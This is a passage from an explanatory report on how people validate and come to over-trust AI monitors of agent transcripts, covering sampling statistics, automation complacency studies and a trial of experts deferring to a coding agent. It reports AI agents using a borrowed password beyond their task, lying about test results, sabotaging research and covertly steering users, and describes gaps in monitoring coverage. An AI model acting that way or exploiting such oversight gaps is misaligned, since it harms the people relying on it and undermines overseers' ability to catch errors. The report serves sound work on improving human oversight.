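The correction becomes unreliable when misses are rare. If doctors had found 2 cancers among the 40 normal scans, Cronin and Vickers would get a corrected catch rate of 77%. With 1 cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. The corrected rate varies far more in the million-transcript example. Suppose the staff read all 1,000 flagged transcripts and a random 1,000 of the unflagged ones. They have a 96% chance of finding no harm in the second group, which gives a corrected catch rate of 100%. If they find one harmful transcript, it stands for 999 misses, and the corrected rate drops to 6%. The true rate is 60%, and no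 result from this sample would come close to it.

Checking every flag and a random sample of the rest is practical for less rare events. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend it for algorithms that search medical records. They tried it on an algorithm that looks for recurrent breast cancer in the records of 3,336 patients, with samples of 125 to 175 unflagged records. Breast cancer recurs in far more than one patient in 10,000, so even a sample that small could include a miss.

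In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited an AI monitor that reads conversations between users and Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and flags those that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians read 600 conversations, drawn at random from 20,000, without knowing the monitor's verdicts. They found such a risk in 6, and the monitor had flagged all 6. That is a catch rate of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100% because only 6 of the conversations showed a risk. The clinicians found no risk in the 589 conversations that the monitor had not flagged, which by the rule of three puts the share of misses among unflagged conversations below about 0.5%.

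Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The authors acknowledge that some dangerous kinds of miss may be too rare for a sample of this size to reveal. The base rate in their audit was about 1%. If it were one harmful case in 10,000, as in the example, a random sample of 600 would have a 94% chance of containing none, in which case the audit would not produce a catch rate.

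### Convenient cases and changed monitors

The formulas above hold only for random draws, and spot checks are rarely random. With ten minutes to spare, Ruth may pick a short transcript, or one from a project she knows well, and the monitor may also do best on those. More such checks would not help, because 3,000 clean checks of short transcripts bound the error rate only for short transcripts. GovAI pointed out that OpenAI's perfect score on cases that employees had reported has this weakness.

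Spot checks can also be too similar to count as independent. If the backup agent runs every night and Ruth reads 50 of its transcripts, she has read almost the same case 50 times, and the bound for k = 50 does not apply. Some safety tests run by AI companies have the same problem because they count repeated attempts at one task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cautions that such attempts cannot simply be treated as independent trials.

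Even a random sample of monitored transcripts leaves out anything the monitors didn't cover. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's monitors were not running on the security tests in which its models caused an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reviewer could have checked every monitored transcript without learning anything about those tests.

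An AI monitor may also give different verdicts on the same case. Stamatis and colleagues ran their monitor four times on each conversation. In one batch of 10,000 conversations, it flagged 576 at least once, but 318 of those in only one or two of the four runs. If Ruth checks a single verdict and finds it right, the monitor might still get the same transcript wrong on a second run.

The error rate can change with the workload even if the monitor stays the same. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes an experiment on monitors that read people's requests to chatbots. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a pool of ordinary requests. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool, which came from another source but was filtered the same way. If false alarms tripled in the million-transcript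 example, precision would fall from 6% to 2%, even though the monitor still caught 60 harmful transcripts.

Strictly speaking, k goes back to zero whenever the monitor or its workload changes. The old results can still contribute to a prior. Winkler and colleagues used the old contrast agent's record this way for the new one, but they gave that long record the weight of only 28 patients. A company that replaces its monitor might count 1,000 clean checks of the old one as 30 of the new one. The right discount depends on how similar the two monitors are, which the company can learn only by checking the new one.

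## How do people form trust from a few checked cases?

After a spot check, most reviewers will form an impression rather than calculate a bound or a prior. Psychologists have studied such impressions for decades, mostly with coins, gambles and computer advice. People read too much into a few good results, but only moderately if they know how informative each result is. They make larger errors when they don't know this, or when the failures that matter are too rare to turn up in a handful of checks, and both problems arise with AI monitors.

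### Expecting a small sample to look like the whole

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked 84 psychologists at professional meetings to suppose they had found a statistically significant effect in 20 people, and to estimate the chance that the result for ten more people would be significant on its own. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

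Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect any random sample to resemble the population it comes from. The law of large numbers guarantees this for very large samples, but people apply it to small ones too. In one of their examples, a researcher is studying which of two toys infants prefer, and four of the first five infants choose the same toy. Many psychologists would feel some confidence that infants prefer that toy. But even if infants had no preference, four or more of the five would choose the same toy three times in eight.

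People who think this way are also surprised when two samples differ. Say 80% of a monitor's verdicts are right. Ruth checks five and finds all of them right, which has a 33% chance. A colleague checks another five and finds only three right, which has a 20% chance. Luck can explain the difference, but they would probably look for another reason, such as the colleague having drawn harder cases.

Tversky and Kahneman told respondents about a student who got a striking result from 40 animals, then a weaker one in the same direction from a repeat with 20. The most popular recommendation was to find an explanation for the difference, although chance could easily have produced it. People who find an explanation for every discrepancy don't learn how much small samples vary.

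The respondents to those hypothetical questions had nothing at stake. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, 2017) gave participants an incentive to answer well and still found the bias. Participants overestimated how often short sequences of coin flips would balance between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples would come out close to even.

### Why five out of five is so persuasive

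Griffin and Tversky proposed a single explanation for both mistakes. They distinguished the strength of evidence, such as the proportion of heads in a sample, from its weight, such as the number of spins. In an early version of their study, which Tversky (1990) included in *Decision Under Conflict*, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads from various results, with a $20 prize for the most accurate student.

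Only the lead of heads over tails should matter here. Each extra head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount. A lead of five therefore gives odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, however many spins it took. The students' answers were very different:

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
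| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

Strength had nearly six times as much influence on the answers as weight, when the two should have had equal influence.

The students only slightly overrated five heads out of five as evidence, but they greatly underrated 19 out of 33, which is equally strong. If reviewers react the same way, the main harm may be that they undervalue a large audit, because it will nearly always find some errors even when the monitor is good. If one monitor has passed 5 checks out of 5 and another has passed 95 out of 100, and Ruth starts from a prior that gives every accuracy the same weight, she should expect the first to be right 86% of the time and the second 94%. If she goes by the proportion of checks passed, she will prefer the first.

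Griffin and Tversky also found that people give too little weight to what they knew beforehand. In another experiment, students were told that a coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads, and then saw seven heads in ten spins. The probability that the coin favoured heads was now 36%, but the students' median answer was 60%. So even a reviewer with good reason to doubt a monitor might stop doubting it after a few good results.

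A further experiment, which may be the most relevant to monitors, tested whether people consider how well the evidence fits the alternative. Fifty students saw the results of spinning a coin that was one of two types, and judged how likely it was to be the type that lands heads 60% of the time. For nine heads in 12 spins, the correct probability was 72% when the other type was a fair coin, and the median answer was 75%. When the other type landed heads only 25% of the time, the correct probability was 99.8%, but the median answer rose only to 80%. The students mostly judged how well the results fitted the 60% type.

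Ruth could easily do this with a monitor. A confirmed flag is strong evidence that the monitor does better than one that flags at random, while a clean check of a random unflagged transcript is almost no evidence of that. In both cases, Ruth sees that the monitor was right. If she considers only how well that fits a good monitor, the clean check will reassure her about as much as the confirmed flag, and nearly all of the reassurance she takes from the clean check will be unjustified.

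*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) measured how people respond to weak evidence when they know how weak it is. Its 500 participants were given problems with two equally likely possibilities and one clue, which came in 16 strengths. When a clue should have raised the probability of one possibility to less than 60%, people overreacted, and they treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. When it should have raised the probability to two thirds or more, they underreacted.

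Suppose Ruth thinks a monitor is equally likely to be 95% accurate or 80% accurate. One correct verdict should raise her confidence that it is 95% accurate from 50% to 54%. If she followed the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their participants' answers, her confidence would rise to 56%. That overreaction is too small to make anyone stop reading transcripts. One check would lead to deference only if something else also went wrong, such as misjudging how informative the check was.

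Experience with real money doesn't seem to remove the bias. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than five million sports bets and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. In another version of the experiment, people could buy up to three clues of varying strength, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Reviewers who choose their own spot checks may do the same and check several easy cases instead of one difficult case that would reveal more.

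### Failures too rare to meet

People in the coin experiments were told what kinds of coin they might have. Unless somebody has measured how often the monitor fails, Ruth has to learn this from the cases she sees.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared these two ways of learning in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

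One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a one in ten chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons. Five of the six problems showed similar differences, and the sixth showed a difference in the same direction. People who learned from experience chose as if they gave rare events too little weight, while those who read the odds chose as if they gave them too much.

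The main reason is that people stopped early. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times, and in small samples most people see a rare event less often than its true frequency would suggest. This happened to 78% of the students across all six problems. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

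This predicts too much trust in any monitor that fails rarely. Suppose a monitor gives the wrong verdict on 2% of some kind of case, and many reviewers each check 15 random verdicts. About 74% of them will see no errors. The other 26% will see at least one, which suggests an error rate of 7% or more. The error rates they observe will average about 2%, even though most reviewers see none. If the monitor's error rate is 0.2%, 97% of reviewers will see no errors. Among the unflagged transcripts at Ruth's company, where one in 2,460 is harmful, 99.4% of reviewers would see 15 correct verdicts.

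The experiment probably understates the problem. The outcome of a button press is plain to see, but a reviewer can miss a monitor's error and count the case as correct. Reviewers with long queues may also stop well before 15 checks.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people neglect rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's objection that the neglect comes from sampling error, because people haven't met rare events often enough. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't account for all of it. Hertwig and colleagues had already reported another likely cause, that people give more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of each student's button presses predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

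The dispute matters for oversight because the two causes have different remedies. If sampling error is the only cause, a company can solve the problem by pooling its reviewers' checks into one large sample. If people also give more weight to recent results, an error that Ruth found in April will influence her much less by June, even though she could still report it if asked.

The same difference can lead colleagues to disagree. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while doctors have watched many vaccinations go well, so they may disagree even though they have the same facts. An engineer who has read a monitor's test results and a reviewer who has worked with the monitor for a year might disagree for the same reason.

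### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and agreement

Giving reviewers the measured figures may not fully solve this. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments in which laypeople made predictions with a model's help. The experiments measured how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. Both the accuracy people read about and the accuracy they observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change depending on what they then observed.

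If a company tells its reviewers that a monitor is 95% accurate, that figure will influence them, but the few cases they check themselves can change how much. Making the figure easier to understand isn't enough either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's stated accuracy but didn't necessarily improve how they relied on the system.

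Observed results also seem to affect trust more than explanations do. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), learning whether the AI had been right affected people's trust more than seeing how it reached its predictions. If this also holds for monitors, one case that Ruth verifies could affect her trust more than many well-argued summaries, which is good only if the case is informative.

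Reviewers often never learn the true answer, so they can only compare the monitor's verdict with their own opinion. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on this situation. When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. That effect changed once they learned the model's overall performance.

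One of these experiments varied agreement and accuracy separately. The model agreed with people either 80% or 50% of the time, and at each level of agreement its accuracy was either 80% or 50%, according to *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), which reuses the experiment's data to test a measure of calibrated trust. Some people therefore had a model that usually agreed with them but was right only half the time.

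Judging a monitor by agreement makes sense if the person is good at the task. Suppose Ruth is right with probability r, the monitor is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

rm + (1 − r)(1 − m).

If Ruth is right 90% of the time, she will agree with a 90% accurate monitor in 82% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 58%, so she can tell the two apart after a moderate number of cases. If she is right only 55% of the time, she will agree with them in 54% and 51% of cases, and she would need thousands of cases to tell them apart. The second situation is realistic for subtle harm, since human auditors who looked for sabotage in AI research transcripts did only slightly better than chance.

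In practice, the reviewer's errors and the monitor's may not be independent. If both overlook the same kind of sabotage, they will agree that the transcript is harmless, and the reviewer will trust the monitor more. People are also most confident about easy cases, and agreement on those is weak evidence that the monitor is right about subtle ones, as with the cases that OpenAI's employees reported.

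### From the first few cases to all the others

Ruth's trust will depend on which cases she sees first, as well as on how many she sees. In a 2020 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people reviewed the output of an image classifier. Its overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some people saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Among people who knew the subject well, those who saw errors early trusted the classifier less throughout, while those who saw correct output first were better at adjusting their trust later. Novices relied on it too much because they couldn't recognise its errors.

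This seems to conflict with Hertwig and colleagues, whose participants gave more weight to their latest results. But pressing a button gives a new, unambiguous outcome each time, whereas judging a classifier requires interpretation, which an early opinion can influence. Reviewing transcripts is more like judging a classifier, so a bad first week might do lasting damage to an expert reviewer's trust, though less expert reviewers may not notice that the week was bad.

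People also generalise from one kind of case to another. Griffin and Tversky found that people can become very sure of how someone will behave after meeting them briefly. They had students interview each other for five minutes and then predict each other's choices in a game that rewarded either cooperation or betrayal. The students were 83% confident on average, but only 68% of their predictions were right. They were just as confident when predicting their own choices, and 81% of those predictions were right.

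Generalisations about language models can also be wrong because the models' strengths do not always follow the pattern people expect. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected thousands of judgments from people who saw how a model or a person had answered one question and then predicted the answer to another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the language models did not always fit their predictions. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers to other questions had made them too confident.

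This mistake would be easy to make with the monitor at Ruth's company, which caught 93% of the password cases but only 40% of the false reports about test results. A colleague who could follow a stolen password through 300 steps would surely notice an agent lying about a test, so Ruth might reasonably expect the same of the monitor. Each password case she checked would then make her more confident in its ability to catch false test reports, its weakest area.

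### When one error destroys trust

People sometimes trust automation too little after seeing how it performs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about overreliance on language models, but it notes that people may also ignore accurate recommendations, or stop using a system, because of its past errors or because they overestimate their own ability. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

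Some models of trust give a failure more weight than a success, which can be rational. If a monitor is equally likely to be 95% or 80% accurate, a correct verdict multiplies the odds that it is the 95% one by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. A wrong verdict multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.20, or one quarter. It takes about eight correct verdicts to offset one wrong one, so a reviewer could reasonably become much warier after a single error.

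People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments made a different mistake when they abandoned the algorithm for a worse alternative. A reviewer who finds an error would repeat that mistake by ignoring the monitor and picking transcripts by instinct, but not by opening more transcripts.

A few checks can lead to either algorithm aversion or excessive trust, depending on what reviewers find. Aversion appears when people recognise an error and can rely on another judgment instead, usually their own. Excessive trust is more likely when errors are rare or hard to recognise. If 100 reviewers each check 15 verdicts from a monitor with a 2% error rate, about 26 will encounter at least one error and could become too wary, while the other 74 will encounter none and could become too trusting.

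The two can coexist in one person. Ruth keeps finding false alarms but almost never a miss, so she could grow suspicious of the monitor's flags yet trust it completely when it raises none. That would be backwards if the company fears misses most. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that people can give too much weight to salient experiences. One dramatic catch, such as a monitor stopping a break-in, might outweigh a long series of dull results in either direction.

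### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have varied how many verdicts people verify before they oversee a monitor. The studies above address related questions, but most of their participants were students or laypeople judging coins, gambles or predictions, and none had to decide whether to open a 300-step transcript.

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) used a format that would suit such an experiment. People predicted, with advice from a computer program, whether someone on a speed date would want to see their date again. In the first part, they learned after every question whether they and the program had been right. In the second part, they got no feedback but could earn a bonus by using the program's predictions well.

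To test this with a monitor, researchers could first have everyone read the same 20 transcripts, so that all had equal practice. They would then randomly assign each person to get feedback on none, one, five or all 20 of the monitor's verdicts, with the feedback showing whether each verdict was right. Each person would then review 50 new cases, seeing the monitor's verdict and summary, with the full transcript a click away. Some of the verdicts would be wrong. The researchers would record how often people opened the transcript and how many wrong verdicts they overturned.

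They would also have to ask people beforehand how many of 100 verdicts they expected to be right. Otherwise, the results would be hard to interpret, because the first check should have the largest effect on anyone who starts out knowing nothing. A sharp drop in opened transcripts after one check would show excessive trust only if the drop was larger than people's starting beliefs could justify.

It would be especially informative to also split the people who learn the answer to one case. Half would see that the monitor was right about a flag, and half that it was right about a random unflagged transcript. A correct flag is far stronger evidence that the monitor can detect harm. If both groups then opened equally few transcripts, they would be responding to the monitor being right, regardless of how easy the case was.

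The experiment would need roughly 1,560 people, or about 390 in each of the four main groups. This assumes the main measure is whether a person opens the transcript in one particular case with a wrong verdict. If 50% of one group and 60% of another opened it, a sample that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many trained reviewers, so most participants would have to be laypeople, with a smaller trial on professionals to see whether the pattern holds.

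The result could show that confirming one correct verdict does little harm by itself. This would be the case if people who had verified one verdict opened transcripts almost as often as people who had verified none, and more often than people who had verified 20. Deference would then more likely come from weeks of routine work in which the monitor kept being right.

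## Why do people check less while a system keeps being right?

Ruth opened the ticket in March and left a similar one unopened in June, after three months in which the monitor had usually been right. Since 1993, researchers have produced the same decline in checking in the laboratory, mostly with people supervising simulated aircraft or spacecraft. Some of the decline is sensible, because a system that rarely fails needs less checking. But people also check less because other work competes for their attention, and because they never learn of the errors they miss by not checking, which makes the system seem more reliable than it is.

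### Watching gauges while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants kept a drifting marker on its target and managed the fuel by hand, while automation watched the engine gauges for malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

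The automation caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions throughout for one group and 9 of every 16 for another. For everyone else, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. People whose automation had a constant catch rate detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose automation kept changing detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The changing automation was about as reliable on average as the two constant versions, so the number of failures can't explain the gap. People seem to have relaxed once they had settled on what to expect from the automation.

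In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's catch rate changed. So a steady record wasn't enough to make people stop looking unless they also had something else to do. Reviewers who do nothing but review may still be at risk, though. Ruth's cases compete for her time much as the three tasks did, since every transcript she reads in full takes time from the other 39 in that week's queue.

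Automation that misses at least one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than most systems people depend on. In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in half an hour, either near the start or near the end. Only about half of the people who also had the other tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it when it came late. The percentages are rough because each person had only one failure to catch. Still, this experiment is closer to Ruth's situation, because a reviewer may go for weeks without meeting a serious error.

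In a 2007 study of highly reliable systems, Bailey and Scerbo found that participants monitored worse when the automation was more reliable and when the display took more thought to read. Trust grew with experience of the system, and higher trust tended to go with poorer monitoring. A better AI monitor makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of those that remain, so improving the monitor may not be enough to solve the problem.

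Suppose a monitor's summaries are wrong in 5% of cases and Ruth catches 60% of the errors. Then 2% of all cases go through with an error. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases and she catches 20% of those errors, 1.6% go through. The monitor's error rate has fallen by more than half, but the share of cases that go through with an error has fallen by only a fifth. If she stopped checking the new version altogether, 2% would go through with an error, the same as with the old version.

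People can also keep using automation while it is failing, even if they were slow to start relying on it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the US research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Riley in which people could let automation decide whether a character was a letter or a number. Students weren't especially eager to use it, with 35% doing so in normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. But they used it no less after it had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

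Incident reports suggest that competing work also reduces checking. Gawron cites Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most common reason was distraction by other tasks, ahead of over-reliance on automation.

### How unopened cases come to count in the monitor's favour

In their 2010 review for the journal *Human Factors*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined such findings into a model of complacency and automation bias. It works roughly like this:

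1. A person's attitudes, the automation's record and the workload together determine how inclined the person is to relax. The risk is highest for someone who readily trusts machines and is using consistent automation while busy with other tasks.
2. Attention drifts away from the automated task and from the raw information behind it. The person need not decide to do this, or even notice it.
3. Usually nothing goes wrong, because the automation is usually right. The person has saved effort at no visible cost, and so pays even less attention next time. Some psychologists call this learned carelessness.
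4. Eventually the automation fails. The person overlooks a problem it didn't report, or follows its bad advice.
5. If the person finds out, trust drops and checking picks up again. If not, the failure looks like one more success.

The model has no equations and doesn't predict how quickly checking declines. It adds a loop to the experimental findings, in which people who don't check miss the evidence that would have shown them checking was necessary.

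Suppose Ruth closes 400 cases every ten weeks, and the monitor's summary is wrong in 5% of them. At first she opens every transcript. Then her workload grows and she opens only half. She finds half as many errors, concludes that the monitor has improved, and halves her checking again.

| Weeks | Cases closed | Transcripts opened | Errors found | Errors passed | Errors found per case closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
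| 1–10 | 400 | 400 | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| 11–20 | 400 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 21–30 | 400 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 1.25% |

The monitor hasn't changed. Ruth mistakenly divides the errors she found by the cases she closed. If she divided by the transcripts she opened, she would get 5% on average, however few she opened, provided she picked them at random and recognised every error. A case she closed without opening the transcript gives her no evidence about the monitor, but she probably remembers it as another case that turned out fine.

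Excessive trust based on a small sample at least rests on some evidence. Ruth's trust can keep rising through weeks 21 to 30, even though the 300 cases she closes in that time give her no evidence.

The loop is probably harder to break with AI monitors than in a cockpit. A pilot who overlooks an engine fault will usually notice it later from how the engine behaves. If Ruth accepts a wrong summary about a borrowed password, the backup keeps working and nobody complains. She would learn of the error only if someone reopened the case or the agent later did visible damage.

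### When a missed failure is not complacency

The early experiments inferred complacency from the failures people missed. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots on a flight simulation, define automation-induced complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone watching several displays can look at only one at a time, and should look most often at those that change quickly or matter most. A very reliable system should be checked only rarely, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some of its failures. To prove complacency, researchers must show that the person looked less often than an optimal observer would have.

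Suppose Ruth has 40 summaries to review and time to read 10 transcripts. Two of the summaries are wrong, and nothing in them suggests which. However she chooses the 10, there is a 94% chance that at least one wrong summary gets through. If her manager discovers it later, she will look careless, even though nobody could have done better in the time available.

The objection weakens the 1993 result but doesn't overturn it. People with changing automation detected far more failures while doing the same three tasks, so those with constant automation could have detected more than 33%. That doesn't show they should have, because watching the gauges more might have harmed their steering or fuel management by more than the additional detections were worth. The people with changing automation also had more reason to look, because automation that had just become unreliable deserved more attention.

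In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied complacency by recording which information people opened. Their 24 participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could open the system's readings before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, and measured complacency as the share of those readings that the person didn't open.

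This measure applies even when the aid is right. Participants were clearly complacent by this standard, since they typically accepted diagnoses without opening everything they needed. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked least. Others had also checked too little but didn't make the error, so Bahner and colleagues called such errors a possible but not inevitable consequence of complacency.

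Moray and Inagaki could still reply that opening every reading needed to verify the aid's advice isn't always optimal. If the aid is almost always right and each reading takes time, a sensible person may skip some. Bahner and colleagues measured whether people had enough information to verify the advice, not whether verifying it was worth the effort. Judging that would also require knowing the aid's error rate, the time a check takes and the harm a mistake would do.

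Their method would suit a company that uses AI monitors. To confirm the summary of the backup case, a reviewer needs to open step 212 of the transcript, which shows the server the agent entered, and the ticket, which shows the server it covers. If the software records whether Ruth opened both, the March and June cases will no longer look identical in the log. The company could then track what share of the necessary evidence its reviewers open each month, without waiting for a failure.

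A record of the documents a reviewer opened would set only an upper limit on how much she verified. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people can look directly at information that contradicts the automation and fail to take it in. And if a company paid reviewers by the number of documents they opened, some would soon open documents without reading them.

### Following advice against the evidence

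Automation bias is easier to establish when the contrary evidence is in plain view. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do several tasks at once in a simulated cockpit and respond to events on a set of gauges. Some had only the gauges, while others also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told participants that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

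The aid failed to announce a few events. Students who had the aid responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The aid also gave some wrong instructions, which the gauges contradicted, and students followed them about 65% of the time.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is weaker here. The students knew which source to believe, and they only had to look at the gauges to respond correctly, which people without the aid did almost every time. The students seem to have used the aid in place of the gauges, when they should have used both. However, the experiment doesn't show that people are better off without an aid, because the 59% covers only the events on which the aid failed. An aid that is right often enough could still improve results overall.

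For Ruth, the missed events correspond to harmful transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, and the wrong instructions to a summary that calls a harmful case harmless. Both are harder for her to catch than they were for the students, because she must open and understand a 300-step transcript before she can find the error.

Professionals make the same errors. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, the automation missed several events, and airline pilots overlooked about half of them. When a false message reported an engine fire, nearly all the pilots who saw it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong.

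In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much that run affected their later ratings.

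In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The training didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores. It may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

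### Whose judgment, when a coin chose the advice?

In all these trials the advice was either right or wrong. Much of a reviewer's work is less clear-cut, such as deciding whether an agent that borrowed a password had gone beyond its instructions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether experts defer on such judgment calls. In this trial, mentioned earlier, people chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time.

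The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or end an advice programme for farmers. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued for that option openly and honestly, but participants didn't know that the researchers had assigned its position.

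Because of the coin flip, the rate to compare with 86% is 50%. Suppose an analyst working alone would choose option A with probability q. The agent favours A half the time and B half the time, so an analyst who ignored it would still agree with it with probability

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

whatever the value of q. Analysts' own preferences therefore can't account for the difference. The trial's main measure of influence is 72 percentage points, the gap between how often people chose an option when their agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin settled 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, people would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those happened to match the agent's side. Together these make 86%.

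Most participants probably did not have a firm view to begin with. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even participants who had taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

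The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. A separate coin flip decided whether the agent favoured expanding the programme or ending it, and this changed people's recommendations by 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This prediction analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. If the result holds, an expert can make the last decision independently and still reach the conclusion that the earlier choices made likely.

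When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A company couldn't detect deference by having Ruth write down her reasons, because she might repeat the summary's reasons and sincerely believe they were hers. A record of what she opened would be more reliable.

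Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate. A good argument may have convinced some participants. Working with the agent also seems to have improved the analyses. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent also had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary agent might not have, and participants were new to the subject of farming.

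Ordinary agents have leanings of their own, though. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran an agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred analysts used that agent, they might reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. Reviewers who read summaries from one monitor could make the same mistake, since a second reviewer's agreement is weak evidence when both started from the same summary.

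People can also find an adviser helpful even when it misleads them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people not selected for expertise, compared a neutral AI adviser with two secretly instructed to promote worse options. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post on the published version, the misleading advisers increased the odds that people preferred a worse option by a factor of about five to eight. In financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people still called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. So asking reviewers whether a monitor's summaries are helpful would reveal little about whether they are right.

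### What experience, training and warnings changed

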